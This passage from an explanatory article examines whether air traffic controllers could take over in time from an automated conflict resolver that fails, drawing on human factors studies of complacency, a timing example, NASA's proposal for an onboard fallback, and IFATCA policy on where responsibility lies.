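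The FAA's answer about the ground stop is a good reason to think that SMART did not cause it, but it does not settle whether the FAA tested SMART properly. That question would be harder to settle for a resolver, because it would have to send its instructions into the control system or directly to crews.

The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so the lawmakers' question about who would independently oversee SMART also matters. An authority that approved its own resolver would need outside reviewers with access to the test data.

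### Can a controller take over in time?

Many plans for automation name the controller as the fallback, but experiments suggest that people who rely on a tool become worse at noticing its mistakes. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict detection aid in a simulator. They performed better and had a lower workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it.

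The lawmakers' letter cites a broader review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). It found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. The studies mostly concern people who were still doing part of the work. Someone who had only watched a resolver for two hours would probably find it harder to take over.

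Suppose a resolver handling 20 aircraft stops without warning, and the controller needs 10 seconds to work out where each aircraft is going, or 200 seconds in total. If the most urgent instruction and the crew's response then take 20 seconds, and a 1,000 ft descent takes 40, the first conflict is not resolved until 260 seconds after the failure. Airliners A and B, closing at 680 knots, would cover 49 NM in that time. In traffic that produces a conflict every two minutes, the controller would already be too late for some of them.

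Controllers would do better if the display put the most urgent pair first, but they would then depend on another piece of software just when the first had failed. A stronger safeguard would be to require the resolver to keep traffic free of conflicts for at least the next five minutes, even if nobody gave another instruction. NATS instructors expect something similar of trainees when teaching them to ensure separation. The rule would reduce the number of aircraft the resolver could handle, and tests with real controllers would have to show whether five minutes is enough.

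NASA's researchers instead propose removing the person from the fallback because of human limits. If the link to the ground failed, the aircraft would rely on a second separation program on board and its own sensors. This would avoid a hurried human takeover, but both programs could receive the same false position. In mixed airspace, a controller would still have to protect nearby IFR flights from an aircraft whose automation had failed.

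IFATCA, the controllers' federation, wants automation to support controllers, who should remain the key element of the system. Under its policy, controllers must keep enough control to intervene in time when something happens that designers did not foresee. Total workload should not increase without proof that people and automation together can manage it safely in both normal and abnormal situations. IFATCA also wants the law to state clearly what a controller is responsible for when working with automated systems.

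Under SMART, controllers still direct the traffic, so they keep their skills and their awareness of the sector. A resolver that issued its own instructions would take away much of that practice. If the provider still held the supervising controller responsible for every loss of separation, it might blame someone who had no chance to act. The provider chose the resolver, the traffic level and the staffing, so it should be responsible for failures that tests show a controller could not have corrected in time.
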